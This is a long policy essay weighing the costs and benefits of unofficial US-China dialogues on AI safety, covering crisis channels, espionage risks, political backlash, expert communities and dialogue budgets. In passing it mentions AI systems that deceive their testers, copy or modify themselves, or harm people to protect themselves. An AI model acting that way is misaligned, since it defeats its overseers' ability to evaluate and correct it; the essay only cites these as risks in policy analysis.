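Some statistical evidence suggests that unofficial talks help official ones. Founders Pledge cites research by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation in conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. Founders Pledge treats this as weak evidence, because milder disputes may attract more mediators and also be easier to settle.

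### Surviving a change of government

An unofficial dialogue can build on an American administration's progress with China on AI after that administration loses an election, even if the new president isn't interested. Some of the outgoing officials might take part, and the dialogue can hand its work to the next administration that wants it. Founders Pledge compares this to a shadow cabinet.

Something like this happened after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration revoked President Biden's main order on AI, and Siddiqui and colleagues observe that it avoided the word "safety". The IDAIS scientists still met in Shanghai that July and in London the following April. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue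 on AI, apparently not counting the talks in Geneva.

The dialogues probably deserve little credit for this return. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, which previewed the leaders' meeting in May 2026, links the subject's revival to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Singer mentions the same model, along with a warning from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI-assisted attacks on banks. Alarm about the new model was probably enough to get officials talking. The dialogues may have given them people to call and drafts to work from, but there is no public sign that anyone used them.

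The hedge also has political limits. A new administration may distrust the people who kept the talks going, especially if they worked for its opponents. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left, which matters because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. American organisers also have to make clear that they don't speak for the government, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiation with foreign states a crime. An administration could also make dialogues with China hard to hold.

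### Crisis channels

In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former policymaker who was then at the US Defense Department told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues with American institutions. Word of it reached the department's leaders, who used an official telephone link to tell the Chinese that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley reportedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any attack.

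This account comes from one anonymous person, and American intelligence may have learned of the same fear by other means. If the account is right, the dialogues conveyed only the fear. The reassurance came over an official line from people who commanded the forces in question, and a professor's word would hardly have been enough.

Founders Pledge imagines an AI case in which one country's spies notice its rival gathering an enormous amount of computing power, perhaps to train a dangerous system. Scientists who know each other from a dialogue could then ask their colleagues on the other side about it. But those colleagues may not know. If they do, the answer may be a state secret, and a scientist who gives it to a foreigner during a crisis could go to prison. Some AI emergencies may also move too fast for this. An AI-driven cyberattack might do its damage in an afternoon, whereas in 2020 there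 were weeks for word of the fear to reach the Pentagon.

An official channel would suit such cases better, and the two governments may soon have one. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The leaders' summit that week ended without a formal agreement on AI, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced plans for an incident line.

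If the line works, unofficial contacts will matter less in a crisis, but they will still be useful. Official channels between the two militaries are unreliable and tend to close when relations are bad. Contacts made through dialogues are most valuable when official calls go unanswered.

### Reaching a closed political system

Officials deal with urgent problems first, so a danger that is a few years off can wait a long time for attention. Founders Pledge calls raising such issues the strongest of its routes to influence, because a dialogue can affect policy in several countries at limited expense. A dialogue takes a warning straight to eminent scientists and elder statesmen, while ordinary advocates must compete for attention in a crowded field. Founders Pledge adds that dialogues are one of the few ways a philanthropist can influence policy in a closed political system.

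In Washington or London, a philanthropist can pay think tanks and academics to argue for a policy. This is difficult in China, where the law restricts foreign money and officials may suspect an influence operation. A foundation that doesn't understand how Beijing makes policy could also end up subsidising dangerous technology. A dialogue avoids some of these problems because participants can make their argument directly to Chinese experts who already advise the state. Those experts can then relay it to a minister with fewer intermediaries to distort it.

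Embarrassment can also help. If one side keeps bringing long research reports and the other has none to show, the side without any may start doing some research.

At the end of the same document, however, Founders Pledge says it has not tried to rank the routes, and lists as an open question which of them is strongest for technologies like AI. Its preference for this route is the author's opinion and doesn't rest on any comparison of results.

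The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied how scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a Cold War series of meetings on nuclear weapons, influenced Soviet arms policy. He found that centralisation sometimes helped them, because reformers who won over the general secretary could use his support to defeat opponents in the armed forces and the weapons industry. China's Communist Party copied the Soviet structure, with its Politburo and general secretary, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further. Drawing on Evangelista's work, Founders Pledge infers that the same approach might work in Beijing but calls this a major uncertainty.

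The comparison holds up well on access, since a message from a dialogue can evidently reach officials near the top of China's government. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who signed the Venice statement, is a counsellor to China's cabinet and chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents these details as a reason not to listen to him. IDAIS participants have also met senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai.

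The value of the message once it arrives is less clear. Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, because their own government kept those figures secret. Chinese AI researchers can read the same papers as Americans and attend many of the same conferences, so a visitor has less to tell them.

The two governments' interests also differ. The Soviet Union could save money by giving up a weapon, whereas China regards AI as a key engine of economic growth (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so an argument for slowing down would have to overcome opposition from every ministry and company that hopes to profit. Centralised power can either help or hinder foreign scientists. The Soviet moderates won their arguments under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to listen, but if the leader isn't interested, a foreign scientist has few other people to try.

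Some developments in China match what funders hoped for. The Carnegie Endowment found Chinese officials and experts talking more concretely about catastrophic risks, and in February 2025 China launched an association of institutes as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that an Anthropic co-founder found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's.

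All this would be likely if the dialogues were working, but it would also be likely even without them in a country that had just started to build very capable models, as China had with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The more safety experts China has, the less it needs foreigners to raise the subject, although the dialogues may have helped some of those experts get a hearing.

Foreign backing can also count against an idea. Founders Pledge says the funders of a dialogue should ideally come from neutral countries, so that nobody in Beijing sees the subject as a Western scheme. But all the funders who have disclosed grants for AI safety dialogues come from NATO countries.

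### Deception and spying

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, covers the risks of talking to a rival. It came out in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting. Heide then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so readers can compare the guide's advice with what the Forum later did.

Spying is the most obvious risk. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Founders Pledge replies that this may even help, because a reassurance has to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report may get there faster than a professor's letter. An American participant in a dialogue on AI and biological risks said much the same to the news site DefenseScoop.

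This works for things the participants want Beijing to know, but it doesn't help with things they reveal by accident or with false claims from the Chinese side. If Chinese participants exaggerate their country's military AI, the dialogue could speed up the race it was supposed to slow.

Founders Pledge recommends that organisers brief participants beforehand on who might be listening, and question them afterwards about what to believe. It also recommends that organisers ask for evidence, rule some subjects out, keep their own governments informed, and compare claims across dialogues. Comparing claims needs care, because if a government gives the same false story to participants in four dialogues, organisers who compare notes will think they have confirmed it.

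Participants also risk arrest. Founders Pledge says that dialogues typically take place in third countries, partly so that neither side has too much power. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has never met anywhere that both the US and Chinese governments would call neutral. The Forum presumably accepted this because senior Chinese officials are much easier to see in Beijing than in Geneva.

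### Helping a rival to build stronger AI

Talks about AI safety can also teach participants how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues call this "capabilities diffusion" and give three reasons to worry about it. Companies may refuse to send people who might give away secrets. Progress at the frontier may speed up, leaving less time for safety work. More groups may become able to build dangerous systems, which would make any agreement harder.

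They don't think the danger is large, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it or present it at a conference. One who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too, and Americans and Chinese in the same room are likely to be especially careful. The exception is a researcher who would happily share his work but hasn't got round to writing it up. He might talk about it over drinks with friendly colleagues, which are supposed to be the best part of a dialogue.

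Organisers can forbid technical specifics and invite people who will respect the rule. Singer says neither side in official talks should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could make a weapon easier to build. These limits would suit unofficial talks too.

Guest and colleagues also suggest that organisers consider leaving out frontier researchers unless their presence is especially valuable. The organisers of IDAIS evidently think it is, since people from Anthropic and Zhipu AI signed the Venice statement. Excluding frontier researchers would make a dialogue safer, but fewer participants would know what the newest models can do.

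### Speeding up the race

Anyone who explains why AI could be catastrophic also has to explain how powerful it could become, and some listeners remember only how powerful it could become. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen others respond to a warning by becoming keener to develop AI faster. Their evidence is anecdotal, as any evidence of this effect would be. A minister who hears that AI might help somebody seize control of the world could easily decide that his country should be the one to do it.

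They advise facilitators to concentrate on accidents, which threaten everyone, and to avoid military uses such as cyberattacks. The London dialogue of 2026 nevertheless covered cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, which both governments want to prevent. The technical knowledge involved is much the same as what a military planner would want.

News about a rival's progress could also lead a government to speed up its own AI development. Founders Pledge replies that both governments already know how valuable AI is, and that a government that knows little about its rival's progress will prepare for the worst case. With more information, it has fewer possibilities to fear.

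That reply is convincing when the rival is less of a threat than feared, as it was with the Soviet missiles. If the rival really is ahead, accurate information will give the other side a reason to hurry. Founders Pledge claims only that more exchange is generally better than less, which seems about right as long as both countries are more cautious than they look from outside. A funder who believes that one of them is already racing as fast as it can should expect less from these meetings.

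Founders Pledge also considers the objection that a slower race might delay technologies that make war less destructive. It answers that competition is more likely to make wars worse.

### Political backlash

In 2023, Guest and colleagues warned that outsiders might see participants as consorting with an enemy, or as conducting foreign policy without permission. Either impression could damage the participants' careers and make officials less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI safety.

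Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel in the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were Chinese. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Sanders had recently introduced a bill to halt the building of new data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, described the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. It pointed to the two men's government posts and many appearances in Chinese state media.

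Sam Lyman, who wrote the attack, called the panel "such an obvious psyop" in an interview for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings replied that any prominent Chinese expert on AI is likely to advise the government, and that these are the people one would want to include. Brookings runs a dialogue with China and lists Xue as a non-resident fellow, so Chan has a stake in the question, but his point is a good one. Funders are paying to reach people with the same connections that make Lyman suspicious of Xue. Even Lyman's institute accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

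Other attacks have come close to targeting the funders. In September 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations against American data centres, and urged the tax authorities to investigate, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). The Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism for spreading "doom" about AI, as *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Coefficient Giving has its roots in the movement, and Founders Pledge posted its theories of change on the movement's online forum.

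These campaigns are mainly about data centres and domestic regulation. But the Safe AI Forum would be an easy next target, because it has American tax exemption, takes money from a foreign billionaire and brings Chinese government advisers together with American scientists. Congress is also paying attention to Chinese espionage. Witnesses at a House committee hearing in June 2026 said that it now targets AI, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). The argument that spies at a dialogue merely deliver the message faster may be correct, but organisers would not want to have to make it to Congress.

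Talking to China has defenders in Congress too, most of them Democrats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) records one appeal. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Representative James Walkinshaw said China's rulers don't want rogue AI agents hacking their water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

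The administration's position is less clear. Roytburg notes that Trump told the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in the same week that his Treasury Secretary proposed a notification mechanism to China. Officials who act this way may welcome quiet help from outsiders, but they could quickly turn away anyone who boasts about it.

Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers protect themselves by inviting hawks as well as doves and making clear that nobody speaks for a government. Organisers can also bring in people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private US-China negotiation. But most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so Chinese participants may feel outnumbered. The most effective protection may be to keep the list of participants secret, which IDAIS can't do because it publishes the names of everyone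 who signs its statements.

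## How agreement among scientists is meant to help

The organisers of IDAIS publish names because famous signatories are a large part of what they have to offer. A minister can ignore an unsigned summary of a private meeting more easily than a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Some of the reasons for funding dialogues depend first on agreement among scientists, and only later on diplomats.

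### Two claimed benefits

Guest and colleagues set out these reasons in their 2023 guide for organisers. Because Heide went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, the guide is probably the closest thing to a published rationale for IDAIS. They had in mind a meeting much like IDAIS, where most participants would be technical people, at least some would come from American and Chinese institutions, and none would represent a government. Participants would discuss catastrophes caused by AI systems that don't do what their makers intended.

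The guide claims two main benefits for dialogues. They might make people with influence over AI more concerned about safety and better informed about it, so that they make better decisions. They might also be a step toward formal cooperation, such as a treaty or a global regulator, which governments are unlikely to reach all at once.

The first benefit doesn't require government action. A dialogue helps if a company's chief scientist comes home and tightens his laboratory's tests. Guest and colleagues expect much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations.

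They had little direct evidence, and drew on one past conference, two series of meetings, handbooks about track 2 diplomacy and their own judgement. They acknowledge that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. Their best example of scientists changing the rules is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the hazards of splicing DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement, and similar bodies abroad did the same. But the Institutes paid for much of this research and could attach conditions to the money. No public agency has that leverage over an AI company that is spending billions of dollars of its own money.

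### Expert communities

Guest and colleagues say their kind of dialogue could build an *expert community*, a network of specialists across countries who share an understanding of a problem and advise their governments on it. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the idea its standard form. According to Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, the members of such a community share four things. With AI examples added, they are:

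- **Values** that give them a reason to act, such as the view that no company may gamble with everyone's lives.
- **Beliefs about causes**, such as the belief that a system trained to score well on tests may learn to deceive its testers.
- **Standards of evidence**, so that they agree on what would count as proof of deception.
- **A policy project**, such as getting governments to require safety tests before a model's release.

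A profession doesn't necessarily have all four. Haas describes economists as a whole as a profession, but says Keynesian economists can form an expert community. Machine learning researchers likewise have similar training but disagree about danger and policy. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has publicly dismissed fears that AI will take over. The people who sign IDAIS statements come much closer to Haas's definition than the field as a whole.

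In Haas's account, experts gain influence when officials don't understand a new problem well enough to know what their country's interests are. The officials ask specialists to explain the problem's causes and effects, then use the explanation to work out those interests. If members of the same community of experts advise several governments, those governments may end up with compatible goals. The experts' influence lasts longer if some of them take posts in ministries and international bodies.

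Haas also distinguishes experts from lobbyists. He argues that experts would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. It is hard to know whether AI safety scientists would withdraw, because recent models have mostly given them more reason to worry.

Nuclear arms control is the example that matters most to people in AI safety. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American expert community played a key role in creating the international understanding of what arms control was and how to practise it. Leaders had never seen a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so they relied on the experts' theories and models. Similarly, nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe on that scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's article and describes the arms control experts as similar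 in many ways to the effective altruism community.

The parallel supports international dialogues less than it seems to. Adler's community was American and developed its ideas at home before they spread abroad. A funder could just as well conclude from this that the money should go to think tanks in Washington. Guest and colleagues also add little independent confirmation, since one of the two papers they cite to show that expert communities helped with arms control is by Matthijs Maas, who had drawn on Adler.

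Nuclear cooperation also suggests that scientists may be able to help start joint work that they have no power to keep going. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian programmes in the 1990s, describes a network of scientists and strategists who supported cooperation on securing and limiting nuclear weapons. Many of the programmes looked promising but later faltered, and observers have usually blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

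### When officials listen

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) brings together the conditions under which scholars think expert communities get their way. The table compares the main ones with the position of scientists at AI safety dialogues.

| Experts are more persuasive when | Scientists at AI safety dialogues |
|---|---|
| The issue is new or complex, and officials are uncertain | Fits well |
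| Officials are unhappy with existing policy | Fits better since the alarm over Mythos in 2026 |
| The experts can reach all the top decision-makers they need | Fits partly; IDAIS participants have met senior officials in China, while access in Washington depends on the administration |
| They try to shape the early debate rather than the final decision | Fits well, since governments have yet to write most of the rules |
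| Competing networks are less united or less sure of their aims | Fits badly; AI companies and defence ministries know what they want |
| Respected numbers exist | Fits badly for loss of control, better for cyberattacks, which testers can measure |
| Their goals suit existing institutions | Fits for safety tests, but not for a halt to development |

Scholars mention uncertainty most often as a condition for experts to influence policy, and there is plenty of it about AI. The main problem is competition among experts. Haas observes that when they split into rival camps, officials tend to decide on political grounds. A minister who dislikes an IDAIS statement can find an eminent computer scientist who disagrees with it.

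Officials may also consult experts, Haas says, to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, to share the blame if it fails, or to justify waiting. A government could therefore welcome a dialogue, praise its statement, and change nothing. But Haas thinks that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes change policy anyway, which is a reason for them to accept the invitation.

Experts can also agree and still fail to bring governments together. In talks on international commodity agreements, a consensus emerged that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. For a funder who wants a treaty, agreement among AI scientists is useful only if what they agree on makes a treaty worth having.

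These conditions come from a rather thin set of studies. Cross complains that most researchers have looked at a single case, usually involving scientists. One such researcher, Anthony Zito, admitted choosing an easy test when he studied European policy on acid rain. If scholars mostly pick cases in which experts seem to have mattered, they can learn what successful communities had in common, but not how many communities with the same advantages failed.

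### What a signed statement adds

Scientists in two countries could be worried about AI and still fail to help each other if neither group knew the other was worried. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing a text after a dialogue, partly to help make the experts' concern *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They hope this would weaken the familiar argument against safety measures that the other country won't adopt them.

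A made-up example shows why the extra layers of knowledge matter. Suppose the American and Chinese governments must each choose whether to test their AI systems carefully or to rush. If both test carefully, each gets a benefit of 10. If only one does, it gets 0. A government that rushes gets 6 whatever the other does. Careful testing is therefore the better choice only if there is a more than 60 per cent chance that the other side will also test carefully, because 10 × 0.6 = 6.

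American officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that Chinese officials are worried about AI. But worried Chinese officials would still rush if they thought the Americans were unconcerned, and the Americans see only a 70 per cent chance that the Chinese know better. Their estimate of the chance that China will test carefully is therefore:

0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent

So the Americans rush, even though both governments may be worried and would both be better off testing. Now scientists from the two countries publish a joint statement. Suppose it tells the Americans nothing new about Chinese worries, so the 80 per cent stays where it was. But they can be much surer that Chinese officials have heard about American worries, say 95 per cent:

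0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent

That is above 60 per cent, so careful testing is now the better choice. The statement changed the decision without changing anyone's opinion of how dangerous AI is.

Real officials would also wonder what the other side thinks they think, and they can have doubts at each further step. Publication helps with every step, because each government can see that the other could read the same text. A private conversation at a dialogue can't do this for anyone outside the room.

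The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If rushing while the rival tests carefully were worth 12 instead of 6, rushing would be the better choice whatever the other government did, and common knowledge would not help. People who think the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others believe the higher payoff is more realistic, while those who think a reckless winner would probably lose control of its own system favor the lower one. A statement on the danger might move some officials from the first view to the second, but it would do so by changing their beliefs about AI, which is harder than creating common knowledge.

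A signature also shows only that a scientist is worried, while the calculation concerns government officials. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants, on average, to have closer government connections than American participants and to be less free in what they can say. A Chinese scientist's signature is therefore some evidence of what the Chinese government will tolerate, although tolerating a statement requires much less of a government than obeying it.

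A joint statement can help in domestic policy debates. When an American company says that Chinese developers would never accept safety rules, a senator can point to Chinese scientists who have publicly asked for them, instead of guessing at opinion in Beijing.

### From a statement to joint work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of what dialogues could be a stepping stone to. Siddiqui and McGurk of the Safe AI Forum wrote it with Bengio and others. The paper distinguishes *coordination*, in which countries acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goal separately, from *collaboration*, in which they do the work together. By this definition, a consensus statement is only coordination.

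They think rivals could most safely collaborate on ways to verify claims about AI systems and on shared protocols. Tests of whether AI systems can help with weapons are harder to share because they involve sensitive information. The Cold War offers encouraging precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Later, American and Soviet specialists worked together on methods of verifying nuclear tests, which helped arms control negotiations.

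Dialogues can prepare for such work in modest ways. Guest and colleagues expect technical questions to be good practice for rivals, because these questions often have clearer right answers than political ones. They also suggest that experts write a joint glossary, since some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, covers both safety and security. A shared glossary seems to have helped US-China cooperation on nuclear security.

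But cooperation among scientists doesn't by itself lead governments to cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. The American and Chinese governments nevertheless held no dedicated talks on AI until 2024, and tightened restrictions on the chip trade in the meantime. To help, a dialogue has to add something that ordinary research contacts lack, most plausibly senior people whom officials will listen to.

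### The Puerto Rico conference

Supporters of AI safety meetings have the most reason to cite a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had recently helped to found, brought together several dozen researchers, executives and writers. They included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Afterwards, the institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people eventually signed it.

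Within two weeks of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute for such research. The institute invited proposals, and nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 it announced about $7 million for 37 projects, including roughly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. This was a large sum for a subject that had depended on a few small organisations.

The order of events doesn't show that the conference caused the grants, although it fits the case for funding convenings. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in the summer of 2014, and Musk had recommended it and warned the public about AI several times before he flew to Puerto Rico. The book could have led to both the conference and the gift. Musk was so worried and so rich that he would quite likely have given money to somebody even without the conference.

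The conference more plausibly affected the form of the gift. Musk met academics who wanted to do the research, and his money was awarded through an open competition, when he might have given it all to one laboratory. The competition drew more good proposals than the gift could fund, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to add to it. Letters or drafts from before the conference could show how much of this Musk had already planned. Without them, we can only guess how much difference the conference made, though it probably made some.

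The timing alone doesn't show that the Puerto Rico conference led to the grants. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both attended, helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, and by the same reasoning the conference would be responsible for that too. OpenAI later did more than any other company to set off the race that dialogues are now supposed to calm.

The case is also weak evidence about rival governments. Most participants came from American and British institutions, and they overcame a research field's lack of money and respectability, not distrust between foreign ministries. People are also more likely to remember this case because they have little reason to talk about conferences that led to no funding.

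### Inviting people who already agree

Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five IDAIS statements, but they were already worried about AI before the first meeting. If organisers mostly invite people who share their concern, dialogues can't do much to spread it. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who are keen to improve AI safety. They also recommend including a range of views, but they mean views about the other countries taking part, such as hawkishness towards China, rather than views about whether AI is dangerous.

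One reply is that like-minded people get more done. Cross argues that expert communities are more persuasive when they are cohesive, because officials treat a united group's view as the considered judgement of the people who know most. Personal relationships can also help a group overcome substantive disagreements. This would justify inviting the same people repeatedly. However, Cross offers the link between cohesion and persuasiveness as a hypothesis for others to test, and unity won't impress outsiders who suspect that the organisers produced it by choosing whom to invite.

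The other reply is that a minister can still learn from the statement that some senior Chinese scientists worry about AI's dangers and will say so in public, which is enough for the common-knowledge argument. He can learn very little from it about whether AI is dangerous, because it comes from people chosen for their worries. So the objection counts heavily against the claim that dialogues spread concern, but much less against the claim that they help governments expect restraint from each other.

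A dialogue meant to change minds would have to invite doubters. Some should be easy to find. They would make the discussion more useful to anyone who wants to know which arguments withstand criticism, but they would also make a joint statement harder to write.

### Texts that say what nobody disputes

A joint scientific statement could easily become the kind of paragraph diplomats know how to write, which everyone can sign because it commits nobody to anything. People on both sides of any debate about AI would sign "AI should be safe", for example, including those building the most dangerous systems.

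The Venice statement of 2024, by contrast, makes proposals that plenty of companies and governments would dispute. In the recommendations, which Gardels reproduces in full, the signatories say that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before it trains a powerful model any further. They suggest making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. They also propose that engineers, like doctors, have a personal duty to protect the public, and that safety research funds eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

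Dialogues deserve less credit for this boldness than it may seem, because most signatories were professors and policy experts who would not have to carry out the proposals, and they had come because they broadly agreed. Organisers who invite a more mixed group can get a statement that represents more of the field, but it will probably be less specific.

Vague statements from scientists have also become much less useful since governments began signing similar ones. On 1 November 2023, the day after IDAIS released its first statement, the American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges substantial risks from misuse and loss of control. Anyone who wants to show that both governments know about the danger can cite the declaration. Scientists now have to supply detail, such as what a red line is and how an inspector would notice that someone had crossed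 it.

### Statements without a meeting

In May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS meeting, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it. Leading scientists in China and the West had therefore already shown publicly that they shared this fear, so a funder might reasonably ask why they need to travel to meet.

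Others in both countries had voiced concern separately. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials. Fang Binxing, a Chinese network security specialist, warned in 2020 of AI systems that might harm people to protect themselves. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default. In the United States, Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings to the Senate. Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are, but it does show that people expressed them without first being invited to a dialogue.

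One of their examples makes the influence of the Beijing red lines harder to judge. In February 2024, China's standards committee for information security published requirements telling providers of generative AI to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Shortly afterwards, the scientists met in Beijing and drew up a very similar list. The first IDAIS meeting might have influenced the committee, or the committee might have influenced the scientists, but most likely both had read the same papers.

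In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that companies and countries are all under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Other signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Each company's leaders can now see that senior people at rival companies want the option of slowing down.

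A website evidently creates common knowledge among American companies at least as well as a dialogue does, and it reached about 45 times as many signatories as the Venice statement. The large letters are brief, though. The Center for AI Safety's text is one sentence, and *Pacing the Frontier* ends in one request that doesn't specify what the tools would be. Thirty people in a room can argue over thresholds, audits and translations until they have something more detailed. They could do some of this by email, but they would lose the side conversations in which, organisers told Founders Pledge, people speak more frankly.

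It is also harder to get signatures from both the United States and China on a letter than on a statement written at a meeting. The first twenty names on *Pacing the Frontier* all belong to people at American companies. An engineer at DeepSeek would face questions at home for signing a petition to the US government. A Chinese professor takes less risk by signing a text that he helped write, in both Chinese and English, at a meeting with a Chinese co-host.

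## What a dialogue costs and which resources are scarce

A meeting of thirty people in Venice or Shanghai requires flights, hotel rooms, interpreters and months of preparation, while collecting signatures on a website costs almost nothing. In Founders Pledge's experience, a session of unofficial dialogue usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. It lists expenses such as a week of hotel and conference rooms, and briefings before and after the meeting.

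The list leaves out flights and salaries. Founders Pledge may have counted flights without saying so, since the same document recommends flying some participants in business or first class. An invented budget for a four-day meeting of thirty people, half of them from another continent, gives an idea of what the money buys:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long flights | 15 business-class returns at $6,000 | $90,000 |
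| Shorter journeys | 15 at $800 | $12,000 |
| Hotel | 30 rooms for 4 nights at $400 | $48,000 |
| Meals and drinks | 30 people for 4 days at $150 a day | $18,000 |
| Meeting rooms, interpreters, equipment | Lump sum | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$208,000** |

This is close to the middle of Founders Pledge's range and comes to about $7,000 per participant. It does not include pay for anyone to choose the participants, persuade them to come or brief officials afterwards.

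One session may also achieve little. Founders Pledge says participants in a new dialogue may have to spend the early meetings exchanging information before they can solve problems together. If the first two sessions only prepare for the third, a funder who wants a solution has to pay for all three, which would cost $624,000 at the prices above.

### The Safe AI Forum's budget

American charities' tax returns are public, and the Safe AI Forum's would be the best guide to its costs, but they are not readily available. FAR.AI, which sponsored the Forum until it became independent, posts its returns for 2022 to 2024 on a page called *We are committed to transparency*, but they don't help much. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki, and *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) records two dialogues that year. Dividing that spending by two would greatly overstate the cost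 of a dialogue, because FAR.AI also runs a research laboratory.

The disclosed grants to the Forum and its dialogues allow a better estimate. They total $2,697,513. The earliest one with a date is from 2024, so they probably paid for the four dialogues since then and not for the first:

$2,697,513 ÷ 4 = about $674,000 per dialogue

About thirty people signed the Venice statement. If that is typical attendance, the cost is roughly $22,500 per participant, three times the figure in the invented budget.

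Much of the difference pays for the Forum's other work, such as research and study tours. Some may also be for a dialogue that hasn't happened yet. But the estimate leaves out rooms that hosts lent for free and any undisclosed gifts.

Salaries are probably the largest cost. If each of the Forum's nine staff costs $100,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, it needs $900,000 a year before paying for any events. The disclosed grants average about that much over 2024 to 2026, so either the Forum has other donors or it had fewer staff for most of that time. If half of the staff's work is for the dialogues, and the Forum holds one a year, as it did in 2025, staff cost $450,000 per dialogue and the full cost is $658,000. This is very close to the estimate from grants, but partly by luck, since the salaries are a guess.

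A funder who hears that a dialogue costs $200,000 should therefore ask who is paying the organisers. The Packard Foundation's $300,000 grant in 2025, for example, would have covered a whole session at Founders Pledge's highest price, but only about a third of the Forum's assumed salary bill.

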